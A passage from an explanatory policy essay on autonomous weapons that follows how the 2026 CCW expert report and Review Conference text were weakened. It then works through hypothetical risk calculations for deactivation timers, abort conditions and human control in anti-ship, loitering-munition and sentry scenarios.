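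Another weakness of the December wording is that "timely" applied only to deactivation, so a drone with a self-destruct timer set for 30 days would have satisfied it. By 1 September, delegates were quoting a shorter version, "deactivated or neutralized in a timely manner", which appeared to apply the time requirement to both. It didn't say who or what had to deactivate the weapon, so a timer might still have been enough. Nor did it define "timely". Deactivation within several minutes might be soon enough after a ceasefire order, but if a bus is beside the lorry, it has to happen within seconds.

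The experts adopted their final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, says American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text. They removed requirements for weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", for users to take ethics into account, and for people to review targets that AI had identified.

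Some version of the deactivation clause probably survived, because deactivation isn't among those reported deletions and Human Rights Watch (2026) was urging delegates that day to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. A reviewer should rely only on the wording in the official report, because adding "where feasible" or changing "or" to "and" would change which weapons comply. Clause numbers aren't a reliable way to identify the clause either, since it was paragraph 38(d) on 1 September, but by the last formal session 36(d) was about changes to a weapon's mission parameters.

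The report is also not binding. In the United Nations transcript of that session, Türkiye said the text creates no new legal obligations and shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, spoke more favorably of the text at a preparatory meeting a week later, saying it included a requirement of control and human judgement, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria replied that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but that it still considered the text a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

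### The November 2026 Review Conference

Those negotiations did not begin. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the Review Conference in November. However, the CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut during the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold supports a treaty, and the account relies partly on what delegates reportedly said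 in closed meetings.

The drafting will continue until 2028, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), and the experts will recommend whether the result should be binding. A reviewer who has to approve a weapon before then will have to use existing law and national policy, rather than a CCW protocol, to decide whether a timer can replace a person. The answer may vary by weapon.

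### An anti-ship weapon in open sea

A weapon might search for enemy warships inside a box at sea that a patrol has just checked, with a limit of 30 minutes and one strike. Warships are military by nature, few civilians would be nearby, and a ship is easier to recognise than a person at dusk.

Clearing an area of sea can fail. In December 1988, during an American exercise off Hawaii, the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* strayed into the test range despite warnings to shipping. A Harpoon anti-ship missile with a dummy warhead locked onto the ship instead of the intended target and killed one of the crew.

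Suppose a merchant ship enters the box once every six hours on average, and the software mistakes 2 percent of merchant ships for warships. The chance of a merchant ship arriving during a 30-minute search is about 8 percent, so the risk of attacking a merchant ship is roughly one in 600. Large merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio. An abort condition that halted the attack whenever the weapon received such a signal, and that worked 90 percent of the time, would reduce the risk to about one in 6,000. A warship could fake the signal to save itself, but that would cause only a false halt.

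A person who could intervene would still be useful if the two sides agreed a ceasefire during the search or the warship's crew surrendered. Either is unlikely in a given half hour, so automatic halts can reasonably replace that person here. The one-strike limit also matters after a hit, because sailors who have abandoned ship are protected and a second weapon might not recognise them.

The conclusion changes if the search is long. In a 12-hour search without the radio check, the risk of attacking a merchant ship is about 4 percent. A weapon that waits on the seabed for a month is effectively a mine, and nobody can predict which ships will pass over it.

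### A loitering munition near a town

Suppose a loitering munition is searching for rocket launchers beside a town, and jamming cuts its link at the start of a two-hour search. As in the earlier example, events that should cancel an attack happen once every ten hours on average. The munition's automatic halts respond to 48 percent of them. In 1,000 such searches there would be about 200 such events, and the halts would miss about 104 of them.

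A permission that expires after five minutes would reduce the number of missed events far more than better sensors could. In five minutes, 1,000 weapons would encounter about 8 events, and the halts would miss about 4 of them. In a two-hour search, even halts that detected everything the sensors could see would miss 80. Not every missed event leads to a wrongful strike, but a reviewer should ask for a shorter permission before better sensors.

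The main argument against stopping is that it can also harm people, because a launcher that the munition fails to destroy may go on shelling a city. If a person has already identified that launcher, the munition can finish the attack without a link, provided little time has passed and its abort conditions still work. That risk doesn't justify starting a new search. Near a town, automatic halts can replace a person for a few minutes at most, and at night perhaps not at all, because nobody can learn who has entered the area.

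A commander who needs a longer search has to keep some contact with the munition. A low-data-rate channel that can carry a stop command would be enough if the person using it had other sources of information, such as a scout or a telephone line to the town. If jamming blocks even that channel and a fibre-optic drone can't reach the area, the munition should stay on the ground until a person has found a target for it.

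### A sentry cut off from command

An armed robot guarding a position can be cut off from its operators, or its operators can be cut off from headquarters. Soldiers nearby who can still control the robot's gun through a cable can override it, but they may lack news from headquarters. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in a similar situation. People on the spot can judge what they see, but they need stricter rules for opening fire when they can't find out who else is expected in the area.

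If nobody is in contact with the robot, it has to rely on automatic halts alone, perhaps for days. Suppose 10 harmless people pass each day and the robot mistakes 4 percent of them for attackers. The chance that it fires at one or more of them is about 34 percent after one day and 71 percent after three. The risk grows because each person who passes is another chance for a mistake, even if the software gets no worse, and no one is there to notice the first mistake.

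Singapore's argument about speed is a good reason to let a ship's gun fire by itself in a small sector for a short time, but it doesn't apply to a robot alone at a crossroads, because the robot can hold its fire until someone shoots at it.

Making the robot wait for a shot before it fires still doesn't enable it to recognise that a wounded soldier is crawling towards it to surrender, or that the battle has moved on and families are coming home. An unattended sentry should therefore lock its gun when its permission to fire expires. An army that needs the road guarded for longer can run a cable to an operator in a shelter a few hundred metres away.
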